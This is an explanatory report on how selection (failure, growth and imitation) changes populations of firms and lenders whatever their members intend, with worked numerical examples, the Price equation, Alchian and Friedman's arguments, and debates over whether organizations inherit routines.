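# How Selection Shapes Organizations Regardless of Their Members' Aims

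## What it means for organizations to be selected

Organizational selection occurs when organizations with different traits close, grow or attract imitators at different rates, so that over time some traits become common among them and others rare. Economists and sociologists borrowed the idea from evolutionary biology to explain why the firms in an industry, or the agencies of a government, have the traits they do.

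A population of organizations can change in a direction that no member intends or even notices, because some organizations close and founders copy the survivors. Versions of this idea are old. Max Weber wrote that manufacturers must follow the norms of capitalism or go out of business, and the economist Armen Alchian argued in 1950 that profits and losses could favour some kinds of conduct whatever the owners intended.

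An organization here is a lasting group with its own boundary, roles and resources, such as a firm, a charity or a government agency. An organizational form is the set of core features (goals, authority structure, technology, market) shared by organizations of the same kind. A credit union and an investment bank both lend money, but they differ in form. A population is all the organizations of one form that draw on the same resources in a given place and period, such as the credit unions of one state during one decade. The boundary of a population is partly the researcher's choice, since no two organizations face identical conditions.

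Selection is change in a population's make-up that occurs because organizations with different traits survive, grow or are copied at different rates. Adaptation is change that an existing organization makes to itself. (Biologists often use "adaptation" in nearly the opposite sense, for a product of selection.) *The Nature and Units of Social Selection*, by the economists Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), makes much the same distinction. In their account, selection changes the composition of a population while its members' properties stay constant, whereas learning and experiment change the members while the population stays constant.

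Whether a change counts as selection or adaptation depends on the unit being studied. If a country's canal companies fail and railway companies replace them, no company has adapted, but someone who studies whole economies could fairly say that the transport system has. In this report, the unit is the organization unless the text says otherwise.

### The three conditions

Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, gave the best-known statement of what selection needs. Lewontin, a biologist, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles, which in slightly loosened wording are these:

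1. Variation: the members of a population differ from one another.
2. Inheritance: offspring resemble their parents.
3. Differential survival or reproduction: members with different traits last, or leave offspring, at different rates.

While all three conditions hold, the population will evolve, but the condition on inheritance can be looser than Lewontin made it in 1970. He required that fitness itself (an individual's contribution to later generations) pass from parent to offspring. *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection* (Godfrey-Smith 2007) points out that only the trait has to be inherited, not the advantage it gave. If tall individuals have more offspring than short ones, and height is heritable, the next generation will be taller even if height makes no difference to anyone's success from then on. This matters for organizations because their conditions change quickly. A single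 recession in which cautious lenders outlast reckless ones can leave a more cautious population of lenders, even if caution confers no advantage in the following decade.

The conditions for selection don't include genes or scarcity, though people tend to assume they do. Lewontin wrote that the population would evolve whether the resemblance between parent and offspring was genetic or cultural, so the argument can apply to organizations. To show that scarcity isn't required, he gave the example of two bacterial strains growing in more nutrient broth than they can use. Neither takes anything from the other, but one divides faster, so its share of the population rises. Similarly, one kind of lender can gain market share over another in a booming market even if neither loses customers to the other.

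The resemblance also does not have to be close. Godfrey-Smith argues that, if the other conditions are met, parent and offspring need only be more alike than two randomly chosen individuals of different generations. A new lender that copies half of an older lender's rulebook and improvises the rest may still resemble the older one enough.

### One hundred lenders

In a hypothetical population of 100 lenders, half are strict about whom they lend to and half are lenient. Each year 10% of the strict lenders and 20% of the lenient ones fail, and new lenders replace them, keeping the total at 100. No lender ever changes its policy. How the mix changes depends on where the new lenders get their policies.

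Suppose first that newcomers copy the survivors in proportion to their numbers. After one year, 45 strict and 40 lenient lenders remain, and the 15 newcomers split in the same ratio. The odds of being strict (strict lenders divided by lenient ones) have risen from 1 to 45/40, or 1.125, which is the ratio of the two survival rates, 0.9/0.8. The odds rise by that factor every year, so after ten years they are 1.125 to the tenth power, or about 3.25. About 76% of lenders are then strict, and eventually almost all are.

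Now suppose that newcomers pay no attention to who has survived, and half of them are strict and half lenient every year. If S is the number of strict lenders this year, next year's number is

0.9S + ½ × [0.1S + 0.2(100 − S)] = 0.85S + 10.

The first term is the number of strict lenders that survive, and the second is the strict half of the replacements. The number of strict lenders stops changing when S = 0.85S + 10, which gives S = 66.7. At that point about 6.7 strict lenders and 6.7 lenient ones fail each year, and the newcomers replace them exactly. The strict share therefore stays at two thirds, even though lenient lenders still fail at twice the rate.

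| Year | Strict share if newcomers copy survivors | Strict share if newcomers are half and half | Lenders left if nobody enters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 100 |
| 1 | 53% | 53% | 85 |
| 5 | 64% | 59% | 46 |
| 10 | 76% | 63% | 23 |
| 20 | 91% | 66% | 7 |

The failure rates are identical in the two cases, and the results are nearly the same in the first year. The later gap is entirely due to inheritance. Each year's change builds on the last with copying, but without it, lenient entrants keep diluting the change until the population settles at a point where the dilution and the failures offset each other. Predicting how far selection will change a population therefore requires looking at the entrants as well as the failures.

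The last column shows a third case, in which no new lenders enter. The strict share follows the same path as under copying, because copying survivors in proportion doesn't change their ratio. But the population falls to 23 lenders after ten years and about 7 after twenty. Hodgson and Knudsen call this kind of elimination subset selection, and note that each round uses up variation until the process stops. They reserve the term generative selection for cycles in which entities are replicated with small errors and recombinations, which supply new variation and so allow the cycle to continue indefinitely. The lenders who copy perfectly in the example fall a little short of generative selection because none of them ever invents a third policy.

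People disagree about whether elimination alone counts as evolution by natural selection. Godfrey-Smith discusses "culling", in which one type dies faster and nobody reproduces, and thinks it is largely right to call this only part of the process. The broader definition of selection used here includes culling, since bankruptcies change a population's make-up whether or not anyone later copies the survivors.

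The figures in the table are averages, and a real population would vary around them. With only 50 lenders of each kind, and with failures independent of one another, there is roughly a one in ten chance that at least as many strict lenders as lenient ones fail in the first year. A short run of data might therefore be misleading.

A difference in survival doesn't always show selection. Strict lenders might outlast lenient ones for reasons unrelated to strictness, such as a flood in the town where most of the lenient ones had their offices. Hodgson and Knudsen use "sorting" for only the observation that some kinds survive more than others, and insist that selection is always a causal claim. In their example, wolverines catch the slowest reindeer in a herd, while an avalanche buries some at random. Both can change the herd's average speed, but only the wolverines give a reason to expect further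 change in the same direction next year.

### Elimination, growth, imitation and deliberate change

Suppose a researcher finds that strict lenders' share of lending rose from 50% to 53% in a year. The rise has at least four possible explanations, each with different implications for what happens next.

Elimination is the case just worked through: more lenient lenders closed.

Differential growth doesn't require any closures. Suppose every lender survives, and strict lenders' loan books grow by 12.5% a year while lenient lenders' books stay the same size. After ten years strict lenders hold about 76% of all lending, the same figure as before, but they are still half of the lenders. Whether the population has changed depends on whether one counts organizations or the business they do. Rates of founding can matter in a similar way. Godfrey-Smith describes two types whose members all eventually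 split into two, with one type splitting sooner. All members leave the same number of immediate offspring, yet the faster type takes over. Two chains of lenders whose branches each split into two would behave like this if one chain's branches split every year and the other's every two years.

Imitation is harder to classify because either a new organization or an existing one can do the copying. If a founder models a new lender on a strict one, no existing organization has changed, so the copying counts as selection. A lenient lender that adopts a strict rival's rules has changed itself, which is adaptation by the definitions above. Someone who treats rules rather than lenders as the unit of selection can say that the strict rules "reproduced" in both cases, but a study of lenders should count the two cases separately.

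That second kind of imitation is one form of deliberate change. A lender may also tighten its rules because its managers worked out the risks themselves, or because a new owner prefers stricter ones.

There is a standard way of separating these contributions, which the population geneticist George Price devised and which Hodgson and Knudsen set out for social populations. In their notation,

ē ΔX = Cov(eᵢ, xᵢ) + E(eᵢ Δxᵢ).

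Here xᵢ is the trait of organization i, eᵢ is its fitness (how much of the organization, counting any copies, is present in the next period), ē is average fitness, and ΔX is the change in the population's average trait. The covariance term measures selection, and is nonzero when organizations with more of the trait have higher or lower fitness than the rest. The expectation term measures change within organizations, weighted by each one's fitness.

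In the lender example, let strict lenders score 1 and lenient ones 0. In the first year, before any newcomers arrive, fitness is 0.9 for strict lenders and 0.8 for lenient ones, so average fitness is 0.85 and the covariance is 0.025. Nobody changes policy, so the second term is zero and ΔX is 0.025/0.85, or about 0.029, which is the rise from 50% to 53%. If instead every lender survived and three of the lenient ones tightened their rules, the covariance would be zero and the second term 0.03. The strict share would again rise to 53%, but without any selection. In real data both terms usually contribute, and they can have opposite effects, as when surviving lenders relax their standards during a boom while failures continue to remove the most lenient.

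Organization theorists have long argued about how large each term tends to be. Astley and Van de Ven (1983), in *Central Perspectives and Debates in Organization Theory*, describe one camp that held that organizations respond to a changing environment by rearranging their internal structure. Another camp, which included the sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, replied that this exaggerates how freely managers can adjust. They argued that precedent, internal politics and money already sunk in equipment hold an organization in place, so when conditions shift, the old form dies out and new organizations of another form appear. The lender example assumes the second view, since no lender in it can change.

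### What "independent of members' aims" means

Lenders adopt their policies for different reasons. One founder is cautious by temperament, another thinks poor borrowers deserve a chance, and a third hopes to sell the business before the loans go bad. These aims help cause the variation among lenders, but they do not determine which variants last. In the example, a strict lender has a 10% chance of failing whether it is strict out of prudence or snobbery, and a lenient lender has a 20% chance even if its intentions are good.

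A rough test of whether motives affect selection directly is to imagine an organization behaving the same way for different reasons. If its chances of survival stay the same, its motives affect selection only through the conduct they produce. Sometimes its chances would change, as when depositors might stay with a lender through a bad year because they believe in its charitable purpose. That purpose is then one of the traits on which the lender's survival depends, and selection can favour or eliminate it like any other trait.

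Human choice still plays a part in selection. Hodgson and Knudsen stress that managers' deliberate choices are among the causes when firms go bankrupt, though the overall outcome may not reflect any one person's or group's decision. Depositors who withdraw their savings and borrowers who default are each looking after their own affairs, and none of them is deciding how strict the population of lenders should be. A regulator who shuts down lenient lenders does decide this, from outside the population, but the arithmetic of selection is the same. Biologists likewise treat animal breeding as selection, with the breeder's preference as the criterion.

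Members' aims can also matter a great deal to the final mix. If every founder studied the failure records and opened a strict lender, the share of strict lenders would rise quickly, mostly because of the founders' foresight. Godfrey-Smith allows for this. Selection can still act on variation that is already aimed at success, but it may explain less of the result than if the variation were random.

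Selection that operates independently of aims does not necessarily produce the best outcome either. Hodgson and Knudsen observe that selection would occur even if a dictator eliminated the most efficient firms. If a government rescued lenient lenders but not strict ones, the failure rates could reverse, and selection would then spread leniency, as described by the same equations. Even in the original example, the success of strict lenders does not measure the effect on the people they turned away, some of whom would have repaid.

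Selection is least independent of members' aims where organizations have power over the conditions they face. Powerful groups can sometimes change the selection rules, as a large bank does when it lobbies successfully for a rescue scheme. According to Astley and Van de Ven, the population ecologists, who favor selection as an explanation, admitted that their model works much better for small, powerless organizations than for large ones with political connections, which seldom fail. One proposal for reconciling selection with adaptation was that selection acts mainly on young organizations. An organization that survives its first years and expands into several markets may later be able to adapt to changes that would have destroyed it when it was small.

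## How losses can favour behaviour that nobody chose

The example assumed the failure rates of the strict and lenient lenders. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, Alchian (1950) reasoned that business failure would depend on behaviour because a firm that keeps making losses eventually runs out of money. From this he argued that economists could predict how an industry would change even if its owners did not understand what they were doing.

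Alchian's article grew out of a dispute about whether businessmen think the way textbooks describe, expanding output until one more unit costs as much as it brings in. The economist Richard Lester had argued that they don't, and Fritz Machlup had replied that they do. Alchian later called both positions irrelevant, in a remark quoted in *One Analogy Can Hide Another* (Levallois, 2008).

### Alchian's argument

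Alchian began with the uncertainty of outcomes: any action has a range of possible results, and the ranges for different actions overlap. Suppose a baker can open a shop in the city centre or in a suburb. The city-centre shop would make an average profit of $50,000, but the result could be anything from a loss of $100,000 to a gain of $200,000. The suburban shop would average $40,000, with a range of $20,000 to $60,000. Alchian thought it was nonsensical to ask which choice maximizes profit, because the baker can't know which outcome will occur. The baker can prefer one range to the other, but the goal of maximizing profit doesn't determine which one to prefer.

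A baker who doesn't mind risk could sensibly choose the option with the higher average profit. Alchian said that choosing this way begged the question because it ignores the spread of possible profits, but his objection seems too sweeping, since it doesn't hold for such an owner.

But owners rarely know the averages either. At the RAND Corporation, a military research institute, Alchian tested the formulas that aircraft makers used to forecast labour needs. As Levallois recounts, forecasts for a run of 1,000 aircraft were off by 25% on average.

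A firm survives if it makes money and disappears if it loses money, whatever reasoning led to the result. It does not need to make the largest possible profit, and it has to beat only its actual competitors. Alchian compared this to a race that the fastest runner wins even if everyone loafs.

Armen Alchian used an example to show how little reasoning his argument requires of people. Thousands of travellers leave Chicago on roads they pick at random, and only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which road that is can predict where people will still be driving the next day, though no traveller planned anything. Those travellers may look wise, but they are still driving because they happened to pick the road with petrol.

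Even long success can be due to luck. In an example Alchian took from the mathematician Émile Borel, two million Parisians pair off and toss coins once a second, eight hours a day. Each pair plays until both players have won the same number of tosses. By Alchian's figures, about a hundred pairs would still be playing after ten years and about a dozen after a thousand. A firm's survival for a century is therefore weak evidence of foresight unless one knows how many firms started and what risks they took.

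Selection makes it possible to predict how an industry's average will change even if no firm changes its behaviour. Suppose half the firms in an industry use ten workers per machine and half use eight, and wages rise. Every owner truthfully tells a survey that higher wages won't change how many people they employ. If 30% of the ten-worker firms close and all the others survive, the average still falls from 9 workers per machine to about 8.8. Lester's surveys and the textbook could therefore both be right, the surveys about businessmen and the textbook about the industry. Levallois traces this reasoning to statistical mechanics as much as to Darwin. Physicists can predict the pressure of a gas without predicting the path of any molecule.

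Alchian then added purposeful behaviour to his account. Owners who can't calculate the best action copy firms that seem to be doing well, which is how he explained conventional price markups and standard accounting ratios. Some copy badly and happen to find something better, which others then copy. He called imitation, innovation and positive profits the economic counterparts of heredity, mutation and natural selection.

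Owners also use trial and error, but he doubted it would lead them to the best action. A nearsighted grasshopper on a mound of rocks can climb to the top of one rock, but reaching the top of the mound may require going down first. If conditions change between trials, an owner can't tell whether the new method or the new conditions caused the result.

### Friedman's "as if" and Becker's budgets

Milton Friedman (1953) drew a stronger conclusion in *The Methodology of Positive Economics*, arguing that economists may treat firms as if they knew all their costs and revenues and maximized expected returns. Similarly, one might predict an expert billiard player's shots by assuming that the player does the geometry. The immediate cause of a firm's behaviour could be "habitual reaction, random chance, or whatnot". Firms whose behaviour happens to maximize returns will prosper and expand, while the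 others lose resources. Friedman thought this process helped to justify assuming that firms maximize profit.

The conclusion has shifted from "survivors make money" to "survivors behave like maximizers". Some recent work stays closer to Alchian. Manne and Zywicki (2014), in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Behavioral Economic Theory*, argue that a successful firm's apparently wasteful layers of approval may curb its employees' biases, and that the firm's existence is some evidence of relative efficiency. The efficiency is relative to firms that failed, so a better arrangement may still exist.

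In *Irrational Behavior and Economic Theory* (1962), Gary Becker derived market regularities from irrational agents without assuming that any of them fail. Suppose households each have $100 to spend on bread and milk, both priced at $1, and choose at random among the combinations that use up the money. On average, they buy 50 units of each. Then the price of bread rises to $2, and each household receives another $50, just enough to afford the old average basket. Households can now buy at most 75 units of bread, and choosing at random, they buy 37.5 on average. Bread purchases fall as the textbook predicts, though no household has compared its options. Habit doesn't fully prevent the fall, because households that used to buy more than 50 units of bread can no longer afford their old baskets.

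Becker extended the argument to firms, which also can't keep producing at a loss once their resources run out. His result depends on the budget limit and on choices varying enough that the limit constrains some people. The result supports predictions about which way averages move, but gives no reason to think that any household or firm is choosing well.

### Market shares over time

Friedman's version relies on successful firms expanding, which the replicator equation describes. In yearly steps it is

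sᵢ′ − sᵢ = sᵢ (fᵢ − f̄) / f̄.

Here sᵢ is firm i's market share this year and sᵢ′ is its share next year. The firm's fitness fᵢ is the factor by which its sales multiply, and f̄ is average fitness, weighted by market share. In continuous time, fitness is measured as a growth rate, and the share changes at the rate sᵢ(fᵢ − f̄), with no division. Either way, a firm gains share only if it grows faster than average.

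Suppose firms A, B and C start with 20%, 30% and 50% of a market, and their sales multiply each year by 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. Average fitness in the first year is 1.07, so A's share rises by 20 × (1.2 − 1.07)/1.07, or about 2.4 percentage points.

| Year | A's share | B's share | C's share | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.0% | 30.0% | 50.0% | 1.070 |
| 1 | 22.4% | 30.8% | 46.7% | 1.076 |
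| 2 | 25.0% | 31.5% | 43.4% | 1.082 |
| 3 | 27.8% | 32.1% | 40.2% | 1.088 |
| 20 | 75.3% | 19.8% | 4.9% | 1.170 |

B gains share at first, but A's growth keeps raising the average, and after about six years B starts to lose share without having got any worse. C never shrinks in absolute terms. If it covers its costs, it can stay open indefinitely, so it passes Alchian's test even as its market share falls towards zero.

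### What has to be true for maximizers to win

Winter (1964), in *Economic "Natural Selection" and the Theory of the Firm*, asked under what conditions selection would favour maximizers. Hodgson (1994) later extended this critique in *Optimisation and Evolution*. Altering the example makes three of these conditions easy to see.

Selection can steadily favour a method only if firms keep using it. If A, B and C swapped methods at random every year, A's growth this year would not help predict its growth next year, and no method would steadily become more common. Friedman's allowance for "random chance" is therefore a problem unless chance only decides which method a firm starts with and the firm then keeps it. According to Levallois, critics including Edith Penrose thought it a serious weakness that Alchian never specified what makes a firm's behaviour last. Economists later proposed routines,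 patterns of work that outlast individual staff, as the answer.

Profitable firms also have to expand. Suppose A is still the most profitable, but its owner spends the profits on houses and its sales stay flat. After twenty years, B has about 74% of the market and A has about 7%. In *Optimality and Natural Selection in Markets*, the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley found that selection favours profit maximizers when firms can grow only by reinvesting their earnings, but may not when firms can raise money from outside investors. Their model also lets prices change as firms grow, whereas the table holds each firm's fitness fixed.

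The better variant must also exist already. If a fourth method would let sales multiply by 1.3 but nobody uses it, its share is zero, and the replicator equation keeps it at zero. *How Darwinian Should an Economy Be?* describes a model in which very strong selection makes this problem worse by leaving few of the firms that would suit later conditions, so the industry adjusts more slowly when conditions change. A bankrupt firm usually can't restart, unlike Alchian's stranded travellers, who could set off again if petrol became available on their road.

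### Surviving by harming rivals

Even when those conditions hold, profit maximizers may not win if firms are large enough to affect one another. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that a firm can become likelier to survive than its maximizing rivals by giving up some profit in a way that hurts them more than it hurts itself. He called this behaviour spiteful.

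Suppose two firms make the same product at a cost of $10 a unit, and the price is $100 minus their combined output. If each maximizes its own profit given the other's output, both produce 30 units, the price is $40 and each earns $900. If one firm raises its output to 45 units, the price falls to $25, and that firm earns $675 while its rival earns $450. The rival's best response is to cut its output to 22.5 units, which raises its earnings to about $506, but the aggressive firm then earns about $1,013.

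If both firms also have fixed costs of $600, the rival now loses money whatever it does, although both were profitable before. An owner might flood the market to get rid of a competitor, but one who simply liked running a big factory would have the same effect.

This result depends on market power. In a market with thousands of small sellers, one firm's extra output barely moves the price, so overproducing hurts mainly the firm that does it. The standard case for maximization is therefore stronger among small bakeries than among a few airlines.

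### Maximizers that run out of money

Dutta and Radner (1999), in *Profit Maximization and the Market Selection Hypothesis*, model a firm that does not compete for customers. Its earnings fluctuate randomly around a positive average. The owner decides how much to pay out and how much to keep in reserve, and the firm fails when the reserve reaches zero. Profit here means the expected value of all future payouts, with later ones discounted.

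A firm's cash reserve protects it against a run of losses, but each extra dollar adds less protection than the one before. Above some level, a dollar is worth more paid out than kept, so the profit-maximizing policy is to pay out everything above that level and nothing below it. This puts a fixed ceiling on the reserve, and there is always some chance that losses will take it from the ceiling to zero before it recovers. Over unlimited time, the reserve is eventually wiped out with probability 1.

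An owner who pays out less than the firm earns on average can let the reserve keep growing. If average earnings are m a year, their variance is s, the starting reserve is y and the firm pays out a constant w, its chance of surviving forever is

1 − exp[−2(m − w)y/s], provided that m is greater than w.

A firm with $100 million in reserve and average earnings of $10 million a year, with a standard deviation of $20 million, has about a 63% chance of never failing if it pays out $8 million a year. At a 5% interest rate, Dutta and Radner's formulas give the maximizer a ceiling of about $84 million and an expected life of about 120 years. If the standard deviation is $30 million, that expected life drops to about 48 years. Certain failure can thus be a long way off, and most industries would change beyond recognition before this kind of selection was complete.

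Investors may also fund firms that don't maximize. In the example, the maximizer's payouts are worth about $216 million today and the steady payer's about $142 million. The steady payer can still raise money if other investments return only $100 million in present value for each $100 million put in. In the model, firms differ in how productive they are, and the better ones can meet the market's required return without maximizing. If new firms arrive every year, those that could survive indefinitely accumulate while the maximizers keep failing, until practically none of the survivors are maximizers.

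This result holds only if firms can go bankrupt, returns to capital diminish and there is no riskless way to earn. The part about financing also fails if others can copy the most productive firm instantly and without limit, because investors then have no reason to fund anyone who offers less. Any delay in copying restores the result. The model leaves out takeovers, which Dutta and Radner admit might remove managers who hoard cash.

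The result also depends on Dutta and Radner defining profit as payouts to investors rather than earnings. They reasonably reject the earnings definition because a maximizer would then hoard everything and investors would get nothing. But under their definition, maximizers fail partly because their owners take the money out. Dutta and Radner also cite a model by Dutta and Sundaram in which cautious firms come to outnumber maximizers, while the few remaining maximizers hold most of the wealth.

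These objections leave Alchian's weaker claim mostly intact. The wage prediction requires that labour-heavy firms keep their methods, that firms with fewer workers per machine already exist, and that the wage rise push more of the labour-heavy firms into losses that nobody covers. It doesn't require the surviving ratio of workers to machines to be the cheapest possible. Showing that it was would also require evidence that somebody had tried the cheapest ratio, that the firms using it had grown, and that neither a rival nor a run of bad years had put them out of business. Alchian warned that an economist who expected firms to converge on the ideal action "may be pushing his luck too far".

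## Whether organizations inherit traits and count as units of selection

In the lender example, strict lenders took over when newcomers copied the survivors, but not when newcomers ignored them. How far selection can change a real population therefore depends on whether organizations inherit traits. Economists have proposed that organizations inherit routines, but some philosophers reply that organizations don't reproduce the way Darwin's theory requires.

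### Generalized Darwinism

Generalized Darwinism holds that Darwin's principles of variation, inheritance and selection apply to any population whose members differ from one another, face scarce resources and can pass information on, whatever those members are made of. Both an island's finches and an industry of competing firms could meet these conditions. Hodgson and Knudsen are the view's best-known proponents.

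Proponents of applying Darwinian principles to organizations call this a generalization, not an analogy. A generalization needs only the features that firms and animals share, so it can hold even if the two differ too much for an analogy to work. Dollimore (2013), in *Darwinism and Organizational Ecology*, points out that biologists already have to generalize in this way, since some organisms reproduce sexually and others don't. By contrast, the economists Richard Nelson and Sidney Winter took ideas from biology without asserting that evolution literally occurs among firms, according to Scholz and Reydon (2013) in *On the Explanatory Power of Generalized Darwinism*.

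Hodgson and his co-authors offer the principles as a framework and leave researchers to add the details of each case. Critics doubt that the framework contributes much. Thomas (2018), in *The Claims of Generalized Darwinism*, finds that it lacks the deductive, explanatory form of Darwin's own theory. *Can Darwinism be "Generalized" and of what use would this be?* argues that these abstract principles did not distinguish Darwinian from non-Darwinian approaches as biology developed. The doubt seems fair when the principles are used alone. To predict anything from the fact that firms vary and some fail, researchers must also specify which trait affects failure and how new firms acquire it.

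### Replicators, interactors and routines

Hodgson and Knudsen borrow a distinction between replicators and interactors from the biologist Richard Dawkins and the philosopher David Hull. A replicator, such as a gene, passes on its structure largely intact. An interactor, such as an animal, is the larger entity that carries replicators and interacts with its environment as a single unit. Selection acts on interactors, and their success or failure determines which replicators become common.

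For a lender, the replicator could be the practice of having a second officer check every loan. The lender is the interactor, because depositors and creditors deal with the whole business. If the lender fails, its instance of the practice ends too, however good the practice was.

Nelson and Winter proposed in 1982 that routines function in firms as genes do in organisms. For example, in a lender's approval routine, one clerk collects an applicant's documents, another verifies the income and a manager signs. New clerks learn their tasks from their coworkers, so the routine can continue after everyone who started it has left.

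Firms also have routines for changing their routines, such as a yearly review of lending rules. This makes the comparison with genes less exact. A lender that tightens its rules after a bad year can pass the tighter rules to a new branch, whereas an animal that breaks a leg does not have lame offspring. Biologists call the inheritance of acquired traits Lamarckian. Dollimore (2013), in *Untangling the Conceptual Issues Raised in Reydon and Scholz’s Critique*, argues that such inheritance is compatible with Darwinian selection, which is still needed to explain why useful changes spread more than harmful ones.

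Hodgson and Knudsen (2011), in *Underqualified*, reject the common description of a replicator as something that copies itself. A routine needs people, equipment and a suitable setting before anyone can reproduce it. Under their broad definition, the original must help to cause the copy, the copy must resemble the original, and information must pass between them. If two lenders check incomes because the same law requires it, they resemble each other, but neither has inherited the practice from the other.

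Hodgson and Knudsen add a fourth condition for what they call a generative replicator, which must contain something like a program that turns signals from its surroundings into instructions. Photocopying a rulebook doesn't meet this condition, but a working approval routine might, since staff take different steps for different applicants. They think that only generative replication allows complexity to increase without limit, and that copying errors must be rare for this to happen.

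### How one organization acquires another's routines

Spin-offs are the clearest case of inheritance. In a spin-off, employees leave to start a firm, or a company turns a division into a separate business. The founders know how the parent company did the work and can organize it the same way, often with former colleagues who already know their roles.

Phillips (2002), in *A Genealogical Approach to Organizational Life Chances*, traced descent among Silicon Valley law firms from 1946 to 1996. When a member of one firm left to found another, the transfer of resources and routines lowered the parent firm's chances of survival and raised the new firm's. This is only indirect evidence that the new firms inherited routines, because taking clients from the parent would have the same two effects. The parent loses any client who moves to the new firm, but it can keep using a routine that the new firm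 copies.

A more direct test compares a particular trait in parent and offspring organizations. Among Silicon Valley law firms, women's opportunities for advancement in a new firm were related to the gender hierarchy of the firm its founder had left. A founder could easily pass on such a hierarchy without intending to.

Dollimore cites similar research on hard disk drive makers, which found that the parent firm's know-how affected whether spin-offs formed and how well they survived. Other studies she cites found that founders with experience in their industry did better than outsiders. That also fits inheritance, though experienced founders may also have better contacts or be better at spotting opportunities.

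Staff moves between existing firms are a weaker channel. The new employee knows the old employer's methods, but the new firm already has its own and may not change them. An idea can pass between firms this way without changing any routine. Dollimore compares this to an infection and distinguishes it from inheritance.

A franchisee pays to operate a proven business and agrees by contract to follow its methods closely, so the new outlet usually resembles the original more than a spin-off resembles its parent. Outsiders copy a business less exactly. A lender can read a rival's advertised rates but can't see how the rival's officers judge a doubtful application, so it may copy the rates without the judgement that made them profitable.

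An acquisition can spread routines in either direction, since the buyer may impose its own methods or adopt some of the other firm's. Dollimore compares mergers to mating because both produce new combinations. The comparison is loose, since a merger turns two firms into one, while mating normally leaves both parents alive.

Because routines can move from one organization to another, a routine can spread even while it harms the organizations that use it. Suppose ten lenders use an aggressive sales method and two of them fail because of it. If the staff of each failed lender take jobs at two other lenders and persuade them to adopt the method, twelve lenders now use it. Selection among routines has favoured the method even though selection among lenders worked against it.

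### Separating selection from internal change

The Price equation separates the two effects when the organization is the unit. In the notation already used for the lenders,

ē ΔX = Cov(eᵢ, xᵢ) + E(eᵢ Δxᵢ).

Suppose an industry has four firms of equal size. Two spend 10% of their budgets on safety and two spend 30%. During the year, the low spenders grow, the high spenders shrink, and every firm raises the share it spends on safety by 3 percentage points.

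| Firm | Safety share before | Growth factor | Safety share after | Share of industry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1.2 | 13% | 30% |
| B | 10% | 1.2 | 13% | 30% |
| C | 30% | 0.8 | 33% | 20% |
| D | 30% | 0.8 | 33% | 20% |

The average growth factor ē is 1 and the average safety share is 20%. To find the covariance, multiply each firm's growth factor by its original safety share, average the results and subtract the product of the two averages:

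(12 + 12 + 24 + 24)/4 − (1 × 20) = 18 − 20 = −2.

The second term is the average of each growth factor times 3, which comes to 3. The industry's average therefore rises by 1 point, from 20% to 21%. The last two columns of the table give the same answer. 60% of the industry now spends 13% and the other 40% spends 33%, so the weighted average is 21%.

All four managements raised safety spending by 3 points, but the industry average rose by only 1. The selection term would be −2 whether C and D spent heavily out of concern for their workers or fear of lawsuits, provided their growth stayed the same. It would also be −2 if nobody in the industry wanted less safety. If the firms had left their safety budgets alone, the average would have fallen to 18%.

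Members' aims can affect the second term, but the term doesn't measure them. The 3 points could come from conviction, a regulator's order or a mistake in the accounts. Each firm's growth also affects how much its decision adds to the term. Internal change would have contributed 1.8 points if only A and B had raised their figures, and 1.2 points if only C and D had.

As with the flooded lenders, the covariance may come from something other than the trait, such as a boom in the region where A and B operate. Hodgson and Knudsen recommend the equation as a way to detect possible selection effects without knowing how the members reproduce. New firms also complicate the accounting. If part of A's growth were a spin-off that spent 20% on safety, the difference between parent and offspring would belong in the second term, even though A itself had not changed.

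Apparent change within a firm may be selection among its parts. Suppose firm A has two departments of equal size, one spending nothing on safety and the other 20%. If the second grows until it makes up 65% of the firm, A's figure rises from 10% to 13% although neither department has changed. *From Firms to Computation* (Harré, 2025) captures this by writing the equation with one covariance between groups and another within them, and extends it to firms with both human and AI members. The basic version has no term for members that change themselves, so it would not account for a department that raised its own spending.

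### The case against Darwinian populations of organizations

The Price equation can describe any group whose members grow or shrink, so applying it doesn't show whether the group evolves as a biological population does. In 2009, the philosophers of science Thomas Reydon and Markus Scholz argued that organizational populations don't evolve this way. They were criticizing organizational ecology, a research programme that explains the mix of organizations mainly by founding and failure, because it assumes that organizations are slow to change their core features (structural inertia).

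*Darwinism and Organizational Ecology* (Reydon and Scholz, 2014) restates the argument that a population of organizations cannot evolve a new form, because organizational ecologists define a population as a set of organizations with the same form. If member ownership is part of what defines a credit union, for example, then a credit union that sells shares to outside investors leaves the population by definition. Credit unions can vary in other ways, but the population can never lose member ownership. Biologists, by contrast, define a population by descent and interbreeding, so later members can differ from the earliest ones without limit.

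Biological populations are also partly closed. Few genes arrive from outside, so a useful mutation has time to spread before outside genes dilute it. But firms can copy routines from any industry. A lender, for example, may learn more about customer service from a hotel chain than from other lenders. Reydon and Scholz see no reason to think that routines pass mainly between organizations of the same kind.

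They also object that successful organizations do not produce offspring that resemble them. In their words, organizations "do not 'breed true' and, indeed, do not breed at all."

John Lemos defended organizational ecology the same year. In Dollimore's account of the exchange, Lemos held that a set can be a real entity and questioned how thoroughly Darwinian a theory must be to be called Darwinian. Reydon and Scholz replied that he had confused evolution with the survival of the best, and that evolution also requires the better adapted to leave more offspring.

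Dollimore agrees with Reydon and Scholz about sets and finds Lemos unpersuasive, but she thinks organizational ecology is an incomplete Darwinian theory rather than a non-Darwinian one. In her view, it lacks an account of inheritance, and treating routines as replicators and organizations as interactors could supply one. Reydon and Scholz accept that routines might be replicators, but reply that the organizations carrying them must also reproduce their own kind. Dollimore then points to spin-offs and franchises as organizations that do.

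Spin-offs and franchises are good evidence that some organizations reproduce. They don't show that most new organizations have a parent of the same kind, or that few routines come from elsewhere, so the objection about closure is harder to dismiss. How strong that objection is depends on how many newcomers learn from outside, as a variation on the lender example shows. In this version, the failure rates stay the same, but some new lenders copy the survivors while the rest bring in outside policies, half of them strict and half lenient.

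| New lenders that copy survivors | Strict share in the long run |
|---|---|
| None | 67% |
| 10% | 69% |
| 50% | 79% |
| 90% | 95% |
| All | 100% |

An open population can thus still respond to selection, but less strongly. A researcher would have to measure the proportion of copiers in each industry, which could differ widely between, say, fast-food outlets and software start-ups.

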